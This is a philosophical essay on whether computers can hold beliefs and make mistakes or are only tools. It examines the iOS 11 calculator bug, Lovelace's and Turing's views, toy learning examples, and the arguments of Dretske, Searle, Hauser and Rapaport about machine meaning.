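# Can Computers Have Beliefs and Make Mistakes, or Are They Only Tools?

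## The argument that computers are only tools

According to an old and popular view, a computer is an instrument, and only the people who build or use it believe anything or get anything wrong. People say every day that a laptop "thinks" the printer is off, or that a spreadsheet "got the total wrong", but on this view nobody should take such remarks literally.

An iPhone calculator bug from the autumn of 2017 illustrates the dispute. Anyone who quickly typed 1 + 2 + 3 into the calculator in Apple's new iOS 11 software was likely to see the answer 24. *Apple properly fixes the 1+2+3 Calculator bug in iOS 11.3*, an article on the technology site 9to5Mac, explains that pressing the plus button started a colour fade that blocked input until it finished, so the second plus sign was lost. The Independent wrote that the phone "thinks that you've written 1 + 23" and gives the correct result for that.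 *iOS Calculator Bug* (2017), a blog post that collected users' complaints, includes one from a man who typed 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 and got 28, which is 1 + 23 + 4.

The users pressed the right keys, no part of the phone had broken, and its arithmetic was correct for the digits and signs that reached it. Apple removed the animation in iOS 11.2 and brought it back in iOS 11.3 in a form that no longer blocked input, so the fault lay in the design, and it seems natural to say that the designers made the mistake. But the reporter's word "thinks" suggests that the phone was mistaken, because it had a false belief about what its owner had typed.

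### Belief, meaning and program

To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief is either true or false, and it helps guide what its holder does. For example, a woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, and she is wrong if the sky is clear. A belief is about something, and what is believed (here, that it is raining) is its content. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that this aboutness is peculiar, because a belief can be about icebergs but an iceberg is not about anything.

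Written words can have content, as beliefs do. A line of ink can be about Napoleon's exile on Elba, but only because people who know of Napoleon use marks like those in a language. The ink has derived meaning, which a symbol has because someone uses or interprets it that way. A person's belief about Napoleon seems different, since nobody else has to interpret it for it to be about him. Original meaning is meaning that a state has without depending on anyone else's interpretation. Whether anything has original meaning, and how, is disputed.

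Anything that can be right or wrong also needs a standard of correctness. For the belief about rain, the standard is the weather. For the 24 on the iPhone's screen, people could disagree about the standard, because 24 is the correct sum of 1 and 23 but the wrong answer to the question the user meant to ask.

A program is a list of instructions for a machine, which executes the program by carrying them out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave an example from the machines of his day. The instruction to add the number stored in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in the latter, might be written as 6809430217. The last two digits specify the operation, and the others give the positions of the numbers. Other instructions send the machine to a different place in the list if some position holds a zero, so it can repeat a series of steps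 until a condition is met. Engineers build the part that Turing called the control so that it necessarily takes the instructions in the right order.

### Four premises

With these words in hand, the tool argument goes as follows.

1. A computer does only what its program determines.
2. People fix what the computer's symbols mean and which of its outputs count as right.
3. A believer's states have content and a standard of correctness that are the believer's own.
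4. A mistake, unlike a breakdown, is a failure by one's own standard.

Therefore computers neither believe nor make mistakes, and the faults that people find in them belong to people.

If computers' symbols get their content from people (premise 2), and a believer's content must be its own (premise 3), then computers have no beliefs. Premises 2 and 4 imply in the same way that computers make no mistakes. Both inferences need a strong form of premise 2, in which *only* people supply that content. If a machine's states had some content of their own besides what its users read into them, neither conclusion would follow.

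Neither step uses premise 1 directly, but it makes premise 2 easier to accept. If every move the machine makes comes from an instruction that somebody wrote, it is hard to see where a meaning that nobody put there could come from. Premise 1 also supports the last clause of the conclusion, about blame, because it traces the bad output back through the program to a programmer. The idea is older than electronic computers. Turing quotes Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

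The most persuasive case for premise 2 is Dennett and Haugeland's example of a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state that releases a drink. A well-made metal slug puts it into the same state, and people call that an error. Suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was struck on American quarter stock, with the same weight and dimensions. The same objects still trigger the same state, but accepting a balboa is now correct and accepting an American quarter is an error. The only relevant change is in what the owners want the machine for, so their purposes seem to determine what counts as an error. Dennett and Haugeland apply the same reasoning to an encyclopedia turned into a question-answering program, and then to a chess computer. They also warn that this "persuasive theme" is "not really an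 argument", and they are right that a vending machine cannot prove anything about every possible machine. The approach they find most promising denies that even human mental states have original meaning of a special kind, which would cast doubt on premise 3.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on the word "own". It must mean roughly that a standard applies to someone's belief because of what they believe, whether or not anyone else interprets what they write. It cannot mean that they made the standard themselves, because a child who writes that 7 + 5 is 11 has made a mistake even though she did not invent arithmetic and got her idea of a right answer from a teacher.

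Premise 4 also sets breakdowns aside, since a calculator with a cracked chip has not reached a false conclusion about anything. Turing also distinguished breakdowns from false conclusions, but he thought it clear that a machine could reach false conclusions once its output signals had some meaning attached to them. Defenders of the tool argument reply that people supply this meaning.

### The clock that does not know the time

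Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing computers to simpler machines. Alva Noë, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, stated the intuition plainly in a 2014 essay for an NPR blog, *Artificial Intelligence, Really, Is Pseudo-Intelligence*. He wrote that clocks may keep time but don't know what time it is, and that strictly speaking, people use them to tell the time. He put Watson, the IBM system that beat human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in the same class. In his view, Watson answered no questions and took part in no competition, and "all the doing was on our side."

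The argument is hard to dispute for a clock. If a clock is an hour slow, someone who reads it at three and thinks it is two has a false belief, but the clock has no belief at all. Its gears determine where its hands point, and people call it slow because the hands don't match a convention that people keep. A calculator can then look like the same kind of device with more parts. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) explains why people talk as if tools had beliefs. They say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because "our tools are extensions of our purposes", so they naturally describe the tool in terms that fit its user.

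The inference from clocks to computers is weak. An ordinary clock lacks almost everything that might matter to having a belief. It takes in no evidence about the time, does not correct itself when it is off, and does nothing further with the position of its hands. Any of these lacks could explain why it has no beliefs, and its being a tool might be irrelevant. Noë also contrasts computers with amoebas. He argues that a single cell seeks nourishment and makes itself, so it has information of its own in a way that no supercomputer does. That may be correct, but it is a theory about life and meaning, and the clock example is not enough to support it.

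Philosophers disagree about whether even a pocket calculator calculates. In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport 2005), an exchange from 1991, Larry Hauser argues in earnest that calculating is thinking and his pocket calculator calculates, so it thinks. One way to reject this argument is to say that the person pressing the keys does the calculating, not the calculator. Noë takes this view in a later essay, *Rage against the machine* (2024), where he writes that computers "don't even compute". William Rapaport instead replied that anything that executes a procedure for calculating does calculate, but that this makes it a thinker only in the thin sense of having one mental ability, and that a calculator doesn't understand what adding is. Rapaport's answer seems better, but it leaves open whether computers have beliefs, because a device can add 1 and 23 without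 believing anything.

Hauser also sorts the usual objections to machine thought. The objection that computers "can only do what we tell them" concerns autonomy and corresponds to premise 1. The objection that their symbols are about something only for us corresponds to premise 2. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, the problem is that a computer's symbols lack causal links to the things they stand for. Hauser treats consciousness separately, as Turing did, and none of the four premises is about it. Whether a computer has experiences is a separate question. People in dreamless sleep still believe that Paris is in France, which suggests that a belief need not be an experience. Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have beliefs, so for them the question of machine consciousness has to come first. That view is an extra premise, which they would need to defend.

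### Written programs and trained weights

The tool argument developed around machines that followed rules written by people. Much current software, such as neural networks, works differently. A neural network is a large set of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training automatically adjusts these weights in response to data or feedback.

A toy with a single weight shows the principle. The machine multiplies whatever it receives by its weight, which starts at 0.5. Give it the input 2 and it returns 1. The trainer has specified that the correct output is 6, so the output is 5 too low, and the training procedure adds a tenth of the error times the input to the weight:

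new weight = 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.5

On the next round the machine returns 3, and the weight rises to 2.1, then to 2.46. With enough repetitions it settles very close to 3. The machine now triples its input, though the program contains no instruction to triple anything.

In the toy example, the trainer who supplied the 6 may well have had tripling in mind, in which case the rule came indirectly from a person. With large networks, people often supply examples of good output without knowing any method that would produce it, so the rule doesn't come from them even indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such models as learning tasks from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions, and as discovering for themselves the patterns they use.

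Addition allows a direct comparison with the iPhone. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how one of the company's language models (networks trained to predict text) adds 36 and 59. It reports that the model uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic cautions that its techniques capture only a fraction of the model's computation. Still, no engineer chose this way of adding, and the company had to study its own model to discover it.

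Premise 1, read strictly, is still true. People wrote the software that runs the network, and the computer executes it, multiplying and adding weights exactly as instructed. But the fact that the program determines the output no longer implies that somebody decided on the rule that produced it. Tracing a bad answer back to a particular person's error therefore takes more steps and is sometimes impossible.

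Premise 2 is easier to challenge. Training leaves a network with internal states that help produce its answers, though nobody assigned them that role. Perhaps those states get their content from the training rather than from anyone's interpretation. But people still choose the data and decide what to reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the weights change "when the model makes mistakes", but a defender of premise 2 can take these as mistakes by the developers' standard, so the wording doesn't settle whether the premise is true.

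Premises 3 and 4 are claims about what belief and mistakes are, and no fact about how engineers build computers bears on them directly.

Some defenders of premise 2 deny that learning could matter to it. Noë does not think that training resembles what people go through: "Humans aren't trained up. We have experience." Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends the premise more systematically, focusing on language models. He argues that only the human who receives an output enforces any standard of correctness on it, however capable the system becomes. In his view, to be committed to a claim is to occupy a position among others who can challenge it and hold one to it, and "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. This is a plausible account of what it takes to be answerable for an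 assertion, but it seems too demanding as an account of belief. A dog that digs where it buried a bone is not answerable to anyone, yet most people would say that it believes the bone is there.

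## Does following a program rule out belief?

People often use premise 1 of the tool argument alone. They say that a computer cannot believe anything because it does only what its program determines. This argument would settle the question without any discussion of meanings or standards, because premise 1 is true of every computer that is working properly.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's replies

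People who argue that following a program rules out belief usually cite Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes to her translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's planned machine. (Turing dates the notes to 1842, the year of the memoir.) In the last note she warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths.

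In an earlier note, Lovelace wrote that the engine could solve a problem nobody had ever worked out, provided that somebody knew which series of operations to perform. One of her examples was the moon's motion. Existing calculations agreed fully on only about a third of some 295 coefficients, and she expected the engine to remove the calculation errors behind many such discrepancies.

Turing discussed Lovelace's remark at least twice. In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he noted that she said the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and that readers are tempted to add "only". He agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he argued that people can give an order without knowing what will come of it, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. He accepted Lovelace's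 remark as a description of how people used computers at the time, when mathematicians planned the whole calculation and preferred to be certain of what would happen.

In his 1950 paper, Turing answered the complaint that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He predicted that a critic would credit the surprise to Turing's mind instead of the machine, and replied that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. He traced the complaint to the false assumption that someone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Turing is right that this assumption is false, since none of the many people who know the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win. But surprise is weak evidence of a mind, because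 people are also surprised by the weather.

Turing's discussion of learning machines is a more serious challenge to Lovelace. He suggested that programmers write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, instead of writing an adult mind. In one design, the machine becomes less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat what it did before a reward. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The company that had to study its own language model to find out how it added 36 and 59 was in this position.

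### Four meanings of "it only does what it is told"

Lovelace and Turing disagree less than they seem to, because the phrase can mean at least four things:

- The machine is deterministic, so the same program, starting state and input always produce the same output.
- Somebody foresaw what the machine would do.
- Somebody intended the machine to do it.
- Somebody else wrote the rules that the machine follows.

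These claims are independent. For example, a programmer may foresee that a strict spam filter will hide some genuine mail without intending it to, and people can write a program that simulates a dice roll.

| | Pocket calculator | Chess program with hand-set weights | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic? | Yes | Yes, unless it chooses between equal moves at random | The network's arithmetic is, but the choice of words usually involves a random draw |
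| Foreseen? | Almost entirely | The method, but few of the moves | Only in outline |
| Intended? | Almost entirely | Winning, but no particular move | The general aims, but not every answer |
| Rules written by people? | Yes | Yes | The training procedure and the arithmetic, but not the weights |

Even a calculator may have abilities that nobody explicitly programmed. In the exchange between Hauser and Rapaport, Rapaport notes that many calculators raise a number to a power if the user presses the multiplication key once and then the equals key repeatedly. The manual often leaves this out, and the ability follows from other things that the designers did program.

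Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes the kind of chess program in the table as the lowest type of game-playing machine. Its programmer assigns numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost and their mobility, and the machine plays the legal move with the best total. The programmer wrote every rule, but in a new position she usually can't say which move will score best without doing the calculation herself.

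Three of the four claims would be poor reasons to deny that a machine has beliefs. If determinism were the obstacle, connecting a calculator to a roulette wheel would remove it, but nobody supposes that the calculator would then believe its answers. Being predictable doesn't rule out belief either. A woman may know exactly what her husband will think when he sees the empty fridge, and he still thinks it. It also doesn't matter whether somebody intended the result. Advertisers intend people to believe that a soap is gentle, and the people they persuade still hold that belief themselves. The remaining claim is that somebody else wrote the rules, and training seems to change that.

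### A spam rule and a spam neuron

Suppose a programmer tries to block fake lottery messages with a one-line filter that marks any message containing the word "prize" as spam. She wrote the entire rule, so if the filter hides a message about her daughter's school prize, she can point to the line that caused it.

A second programmer builds a filter from one artificial neuron, which has an input for each of two words, "prize" and "Friday". An input is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

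score = (prize weight × prize input) + (Friday weight × Friday input)

If the score is above 0, the output is 1, for spam. Otherwise it is 0. Both weights start at 0. After each message a person supplies the correct label, again 1 or 0, and the program adjusts each weight:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (label − output) × input

Three messages then arrive.

| Message | Inputs (prize, Friday) | Score | Output | Label | New weights (prize, Friday) |
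|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim your prize by Friday | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Lunch on Friday? | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| You have won a prize | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |

The first spam message contains both words, and the neuron misses it, so both weights rise by 0.5. As a result, the neuron flags the lunch invitation. The output is 1 but the label is 0, so the Friday weight drops back to 0. The prize weight stays the same because "prize" is not in the message. The third output is correct, so nothing changes.

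The neuron now marks a message as spam exactly when it contains "prize". It behaves the same way as the hand-written filter, so it will also hide the message about the school prize.

The second programmer chose the two words, the formula for the score, the threshold, the starting weights and the adjustment rule, and somebody supplied the labels. Nobody wrote that "prize" means spam. The filter also briefly treated "Friday" as a sign of spam, which nobody wrote or wanted. Turing observed that a teacher who can communicate only by reward and punishment conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. By that measure, the three labels conveyed three yes-or-no answers. The words in the messages came from their senders, two of whom were spammers.

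With two weights, anyone can work out the result on paper. A large network may have billions of weights, so nobody could check its result this way, and people don't usually choose which words it counts. But even in the small case, the neuron's rule came from labelled examples and the hand-written filter's came from a programmer, and this difference seems to matter little to whether a filter has beliefs. The two filters give the same result for every message, so it would be strange if the neuron could believe that a message was spam while the hand-written filter could not. Most people would say that neither believes anything. Some philosophers hold that learning can give an internal state a meaning of its own, but that is a theory about meaning, so it bears on premise 2.

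### The learning rule as an instruction

A defender of the tool argument can reply that the example doesn't weaken it, because the rule for adjusting the weights is also an instruction. Somebody wrote that rule, and the computer produced the weights by following it.

In an early dispute about machine learning, Wiener argued against the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He described programs that paused between games to work out which weights would have fitted the games they won, then played on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer at checkers, using tactics that might be quite unforeseen. Wiener concluded that the makers of these machines no longer had fully effective control over them.

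Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, disagreed in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In the extract published in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

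Both men could accept the same facts about the program. Wiener was right that its programmer did not foresee its tactics, and Samuel was right that its programmer wrote the procedure that led to them. Samuel's talk of subsidiary intentions is less convincing, because a result can follow from someone's intention without being intended. The second programmer wanted to catch spam and specified the rule that produced the weight of 0.5 on "Friday", but she had no intention, even a subsidiary one, of blocking lunch invitations.

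The simpler reply, that a learning rule is an instruction, is correct. Turing made the same point when he asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they should describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it. Premise 1 therefore remains true of trained systems, but it is doubtful whether getting its fixed rules from outside prevents a learner from having beliefs.

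People don't write the fixed rules they learn by either. A newborn's brain changes in response to experience in ways that depend on genes, which the child did not choose. Turing compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. If a learner had to choose its own learning rules for its beliefs to count as its own, people would have no beliefs of their own.

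A defender may answer that genes have no author, since natural selection had no purposes, whereas a programmer wants something from the machine. This difference is real, but the example of upbringing greatly weakens the objection. Parents and teachers choose what a child hears, praise her right answers, and intend her to believe that 7 + 5 is 12, yet the resulting belief is hers. Turing similarly asked who could be certain that his own original work was not the growth of a seed planted in him by teaching. And if a laboratory had edited a girl's genes before birth so that she would learn arithmetic easily, her beliefs about sums would still belong to her and not to the laboratory.

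The important difference between teaching a child and training a machine may well be that the child can understand a teacher's explanations, whereas training only adjusts numbers. That difference concerns what the child has and the machine lacks, and it would matter just as much if nobody had written the machine's rules.

### Freedom

Samuel also argued that anyone who denied his view must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He therefore thought that people have a kind of freedom no programmed device could have.

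Hauser replies to such objections with a dilemma about how people could know that anyone has beliefs if belief required freedom. If people know of their freedom by introspection, through the feeling of choosing for themselves, each person has this evidence only in their own case, so nobody could know that other people have beliefs. If the feeling is not good evidence, people can't be sure even of their own freedom, and their claim to have beliefs depends on a disputed metaphysical doctrine, that some human acts are free in a sense incompatible with determinism. Hauser finds it much less doubtful that he and other people have beliefs than that any such doctrine is true. He adds that the objector must also show that no computer's acts are free in this sense, or ever could be. Rapaport replies "So are we!" to the complaint that computers are limited in what they can do by their physical or algorithmic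 makeup.

Turing had seen a similar difficulty in his radio talk. He said that either the feeling of free will is an illusion, or people really are free but nobody can tell this from their behaviour. In the second case, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be a sham. He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

Hauser's dilemma is not quite conclusive. Someone who feels free could reason by analogy that other people are probably free as well, because they have similar brains and a similar origin, and that computers are too different for the inference to apply. This would be weak evidence, but it is more than Hauser allows. One might also adopt a less demanding standard and call a creature autonomous if it acts on its own goals and changes course when it learns something new. Observers can check for much of this in people and dogs, and a pocket calculator plainly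 fails the standard. But the standard doesn't exclude a machine merely because it runs a program, so it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on premise 1 alone.

Freedom seems the wrong thing to require of a belief. Someone who sees pouring rain can't choose to believe it is dry. She believes it is raining because she sees the rain, and she would be a worse judge of the weather if seeing it didn't determine her belief. Beliefs about rain or sums don't appear to depend on freedom, though it may matter a great deal to whether people deserve blame for what they do.

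### The obedient clerk

Turing's explanation of computers contains the clearest counterexample to the idea that following a program rules out belief. When he wrote, "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations for a living. He describes such a person as following fixed rules, which we may imagine are written in a book, with no authority to depart from them in any detail.

Suppose a clerk of this kind adds a column of figures and gets 4,012. He would have got the same total on any other day with the same book and figures. His employer wanted the sum and had already worked it out on a desk machine as a check, and someone else wrote the book. All four meanings of "he only does what he is told" therefore apply to his calculation, yet he believes that the total is 4,012.

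Someone who obeys an order in the ordinary sense has to understand it. When engineers say that a computer obeys an instruction, they mean that the stored instruction causes the operation. So if the clerk understands his instructions and a computer doesn't, the phrase "does what it is told" is misleading when applied to the computer. Turing drew a similar distinction between rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which people can consciously follow, and laws of behaviour, such as a man squeaking when pinched. He thought that no set of rules of conduct could cover everything a person might face, but that nobody could show that people are not subject to complete laws of behaviour. A program resembles a law of behaviour for the machine that runs it, and being subject to such laws does not stop anyone from having beliefs.

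Premise 1 does establish that, barring breakdowns, a computer's program, earlier states and inputs, including any random draws that engineers feed into it, together explain whatever it does. But a full explanation of how a state arose doesn't settle what the state is about. If neuroscientists could trace every step from the rain on a window to a change in a woman's brain, she would still believe that it was raining. To show that nothing comparable could be true of a computer, a defender of the tool argument needs the strong form of premise 2, in which only people supply the content of its states.

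## Whether a machine's symbols mean anything to the machine

The 7 on a calculator's screen means seven to the person who reads it. According to the strong form of premise 2, it means nothing to the calculator, because people supply all of the symbol's content. Here, a symbol means something to a machine if it has content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation and that bears on what the machine does. The machine need not be aware of that content.

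Dretske (1985), in *Machines and the mental*, argued that the symbols in the computers of his day meant nothing to the computers themselves. He concluded that these computers didn't think or even add.

### Why a calculator might not add

Dretske went so far because, as he wrote in a passage Hauser quotes, if people credit a computer with even one mental ability, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached" and may eventually come down altogether. But he did not base his case on machines' lack of feelings. Nobody concludes that a man can't love just because he can't do calculus, he observed, so it would be strange to conclude that a computer doesn't solve problems just because it never feels sick.

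Dretske's *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), a companion paper, begins by distinguishing what people do with instruments from what the instruments do themselves. A corkscrew pulls the cork out of a bottle, but a pen only makes marks on a lease, and the tenant signs it. Dretske thinks a calculator is like the pen.

1. Adding is something one does with numbers, and a machine can deal with numbers only through symbols that stand for them.
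2. A calculator's symbols stand for numbers because people assigned them those meanings.
3. The assigned meanings make no difference to how the calculator handles the symbols.
4. A thing adds only if the symbols it handles mean something to it.

Therefore, unless its symbols have some further meaning, the calculator does not add. People add, and they use the calculator to do it.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, explains why the third step holds for computers in general. He describes a computer as an automatic formal system, and a formal system as a game like peg solitaire. That game starts with 32 pegs on a board with one empty hole, and the player removes a peg by jumping another over it. The rules depend only on which holes are filled, so people could play with marbles or, on a big enough board, with helicopters. Haugeland also describes a game in which the player moves 33 labelled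 dominoes between two baskets. It looks nothing like solitaire, but every position and move in it corresponds to one in the peg game. He counts algebra and logic as formal systems too. Their symbols have meanings, but the rules for moving the symbols don't refer to those meanings.

A calculator's users can even change what its symbols mean without altering the calculator. Suppose an astronomer lets each numeral stand for a 1 followed by that many zeros, and reads the plus sign as "times". She presses 2 + 3, sees 5, and has correctly multiplied a hundred by a thousand to get a hundred thousand. A child who wants to add two apples and three apples presses the same keys and gets the same display from the same circuits. Because the calculator works the same way whether its user is multiplying or adding, it is plausible that the calculator itself does neither.

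But the third step doesn't show that the symbols mean nothing to the machine. If a tourist misunderstands a Dutch woman's remark about the weather, his interpretation doesn't affect how her brain produced the remark, and she still meant something by it. The fact that calculators respond only to voltages isn't enough either, since nerve cells respond only to physical and chemical signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar objection to Searle. Dretske therefore had to say what people's symbols have that a calculator's lack.

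### Links between symbols and things

His answer was that people's symbols have causal links to the things they stand for. Hauser illustrates this with a line of Prolog, a programming language:

animal(X) :- dog(X)

The line encodes the rule that every dog is an animal. A person may believe the same thing, but seeing and hearing dogs helped produce her belief, or at least could call it to mind. Dogs have no such effect on the stored line. If all dogs disappeared overnight, a computer that held only this line would keep using it as before.

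In another sentence that Hauser quotes, Dretske asked of a machine only that "some of its symbols be actual signs of the conditions they signify". Smoke is a sign of fire in this sense, whether or not anyone notices it.

*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, presents Dretske's approach as an engineer's. He accepts that symbol manipulation alone yields no understanding, and asks what one would have to add. In an essay the notes quote, he says a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient. For the same reason, he thinks a recipe for thought can't include anyone's interpretations, "not even the attitudes and stances of others".

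It follows that users can't give a calculator thoughts by interpreting its display. But human thoughts must then also come from ingredients that nobody interprets, and one such ingredient, causal links to dogs, isn't limited to living things. Dretske's 1985 argument therefore supports premise 2 only for machines that are cut off from what their symbols stand for.

### Searle's two arguments

Searle thought that links to the world would not make a machine's symbols mean anything to it. His best-known argument concerned programs like one by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In Searle's example, such a program is given a story in which a customer leaves a large tip, and it could answer that the man ate his hamburger. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English.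 People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and passes out the characters it lists, and his answers convince the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese. Yet he understands no Chinese, not even the word for hamburger. He concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running such a program, because the computer has nothing that he lacks in the room.

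The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he still wouldn't understand a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objected that something in a person's head might understand what the person does not, just as parts of a fielder's brain solve equations that let him catch a cricket ball. Copeland is right that Searle's conclusion doesn't strictly follow, but this is no reason to think that the room understands anything. Many people who reject Searle's general conclusion agree with Searle about the room.

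In 1984 Searle put the general point in three premises: programs are purely formal, or syntactic, meaning they handle symbols only by their shape; minds have contents; and syntax is not enough for content. He concluded that programs by themselves are not enough for minds. The philosopher David Chalmers offered a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody is fair because a running computer, like a baked cake, is a physical thing with causes and effects. Searle's conclusion is true of a program that isn't running, but extending it to a computer that runs the program requires showing that the machine's physical workings add nothing relevant.

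In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) challenged the idea that machines manipulate symbols at all. His earlier argument had assumed that computers handle symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to them. He now argued that ones and zeros are not part of physics either, because a computer contains only voltages, and a voltage counts as a 1 only if someone treats it as a 1. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

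Defenders of computational theories of mind say that a machine multiplies six by eight through simpler steps, such as starting with six and adding six seven more times, and that each addition consists of still simpler operations on ones and zeros. Searle replied that this still requires an interpreter, because someone has to treat the lowest level as ones and zeros. He said that for a computer bought in a shop, the interpreter is the user.

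An electronic circuit shows how much of this is right. Suppose a circuit has two input wires, and the voltage on its output wire is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

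A circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if an engineer reads high as 1. If she reads low as 1, the same circuit computes "or", because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. So Searle is right that the physics alone does not pick out one of these functions, and observers can choose between them. But the physics does rule out other functions. No fixed labelling of the voltages would make this circuit give 1 exactly when its inputs differ, because that function gives 1 for two of the four input combinations and 0 for the other two, while this circuit outputs the same voltage for three of them.

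Several critics made a related objection to Searle's claim that a wall could count as running a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers and Ned Block pointed out that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone through different states, as its program describes, if its input had been different. Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, but he thought that computing would still depend on an observer, just as being a chair depends on someone using the object as one. Georges Rey replied that a property can be absent from physics without depending on observers. This seems correct, since physics has no term for predators, yet lions were predators before anyone watched them.

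Even if Searle is right about computation, his later argument doesn't establish the strong form of premise 2. It would show only that a machine's symbols can't get their content from computation, because computation itself would need an interpreter. Dretske thought content came from causal links instead, and whether dogs cause a certain voltage in a machine is a physical fact that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the voltage.

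### Hauser's calculator

Hauser argued that his calculator thinks, because calculating is thinking and the calculator calculates. Dretske and Searle both denied that it calculates, because its symbols mean nothing to it. Hauser thought this denial absurd and compared it to Descartes's denial that cats really see and hear. He preferred Dretske's version of the objection to Searle's because it appeals to causal links, which people can observe. He suspected that when Searle said a computer's symbols are about something only to us, Searle was merely denying that the computer is conscious.

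Hauser's first objection to Dretske concerns Helen Keller, the American author who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Her books contain many words for colours and sounds. Hauser argued that if words get their meaning from perception of the things they stand for, most of the words in her books would have meant nothing to her, or much less than they mean to her readers, which he found absurd. Rapaport answered that Keller did have causal links to the world, through touch. This is enough to defend the modest requirement that *some* symbols be signs of what they stand for. Keller could feel water and dogs, and she could learn about red from people who had seen it. The Prolog line can't get a meaning from its programmer in the same way if the computer has no symbols of its own that are linked to the world.

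The objection from numerals is harder to answer. Nobody can see the number two, and it doesn't cause anything, so a numeral cannot get its meaning from causal links to a number. Hauser suggested that Dretske could at most require an ability to count things. But someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the number of times she carried a digit while adding in her head. If such counting is enough, then a calculator that counts key presses, or the repetitions of a step, has enough of a link to things for its binary numeral 10 to mean two.

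Rapaport replied that the calculator couldn't count key presses or repetitions. He thought it instead had links between the numerals on its buttons and display and the internal data structures that serve as numbers. But he admitted that these structures are arguably numerals too, so this defence looks weaker than Hauser's own. A better case for Hauser is a machine that multiplies six by eight by repeated addition. It has to count its additions and stop when the count is right. The count depends on how many additions have taken place and controls what the machine does next, whatever its users think the display means. On Dretske's 1985 requirement, this count seems to have a little content of its own.

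Even if the calculator's numerals mean numbers to it, that is still far from a belief. A pupil can understand every symbol in "7 + 5 = 11" and write it on purpose to tease her teacher, without believing the sum. To show that the calculator has beliefs, one would also have to show that it takes something to be true.

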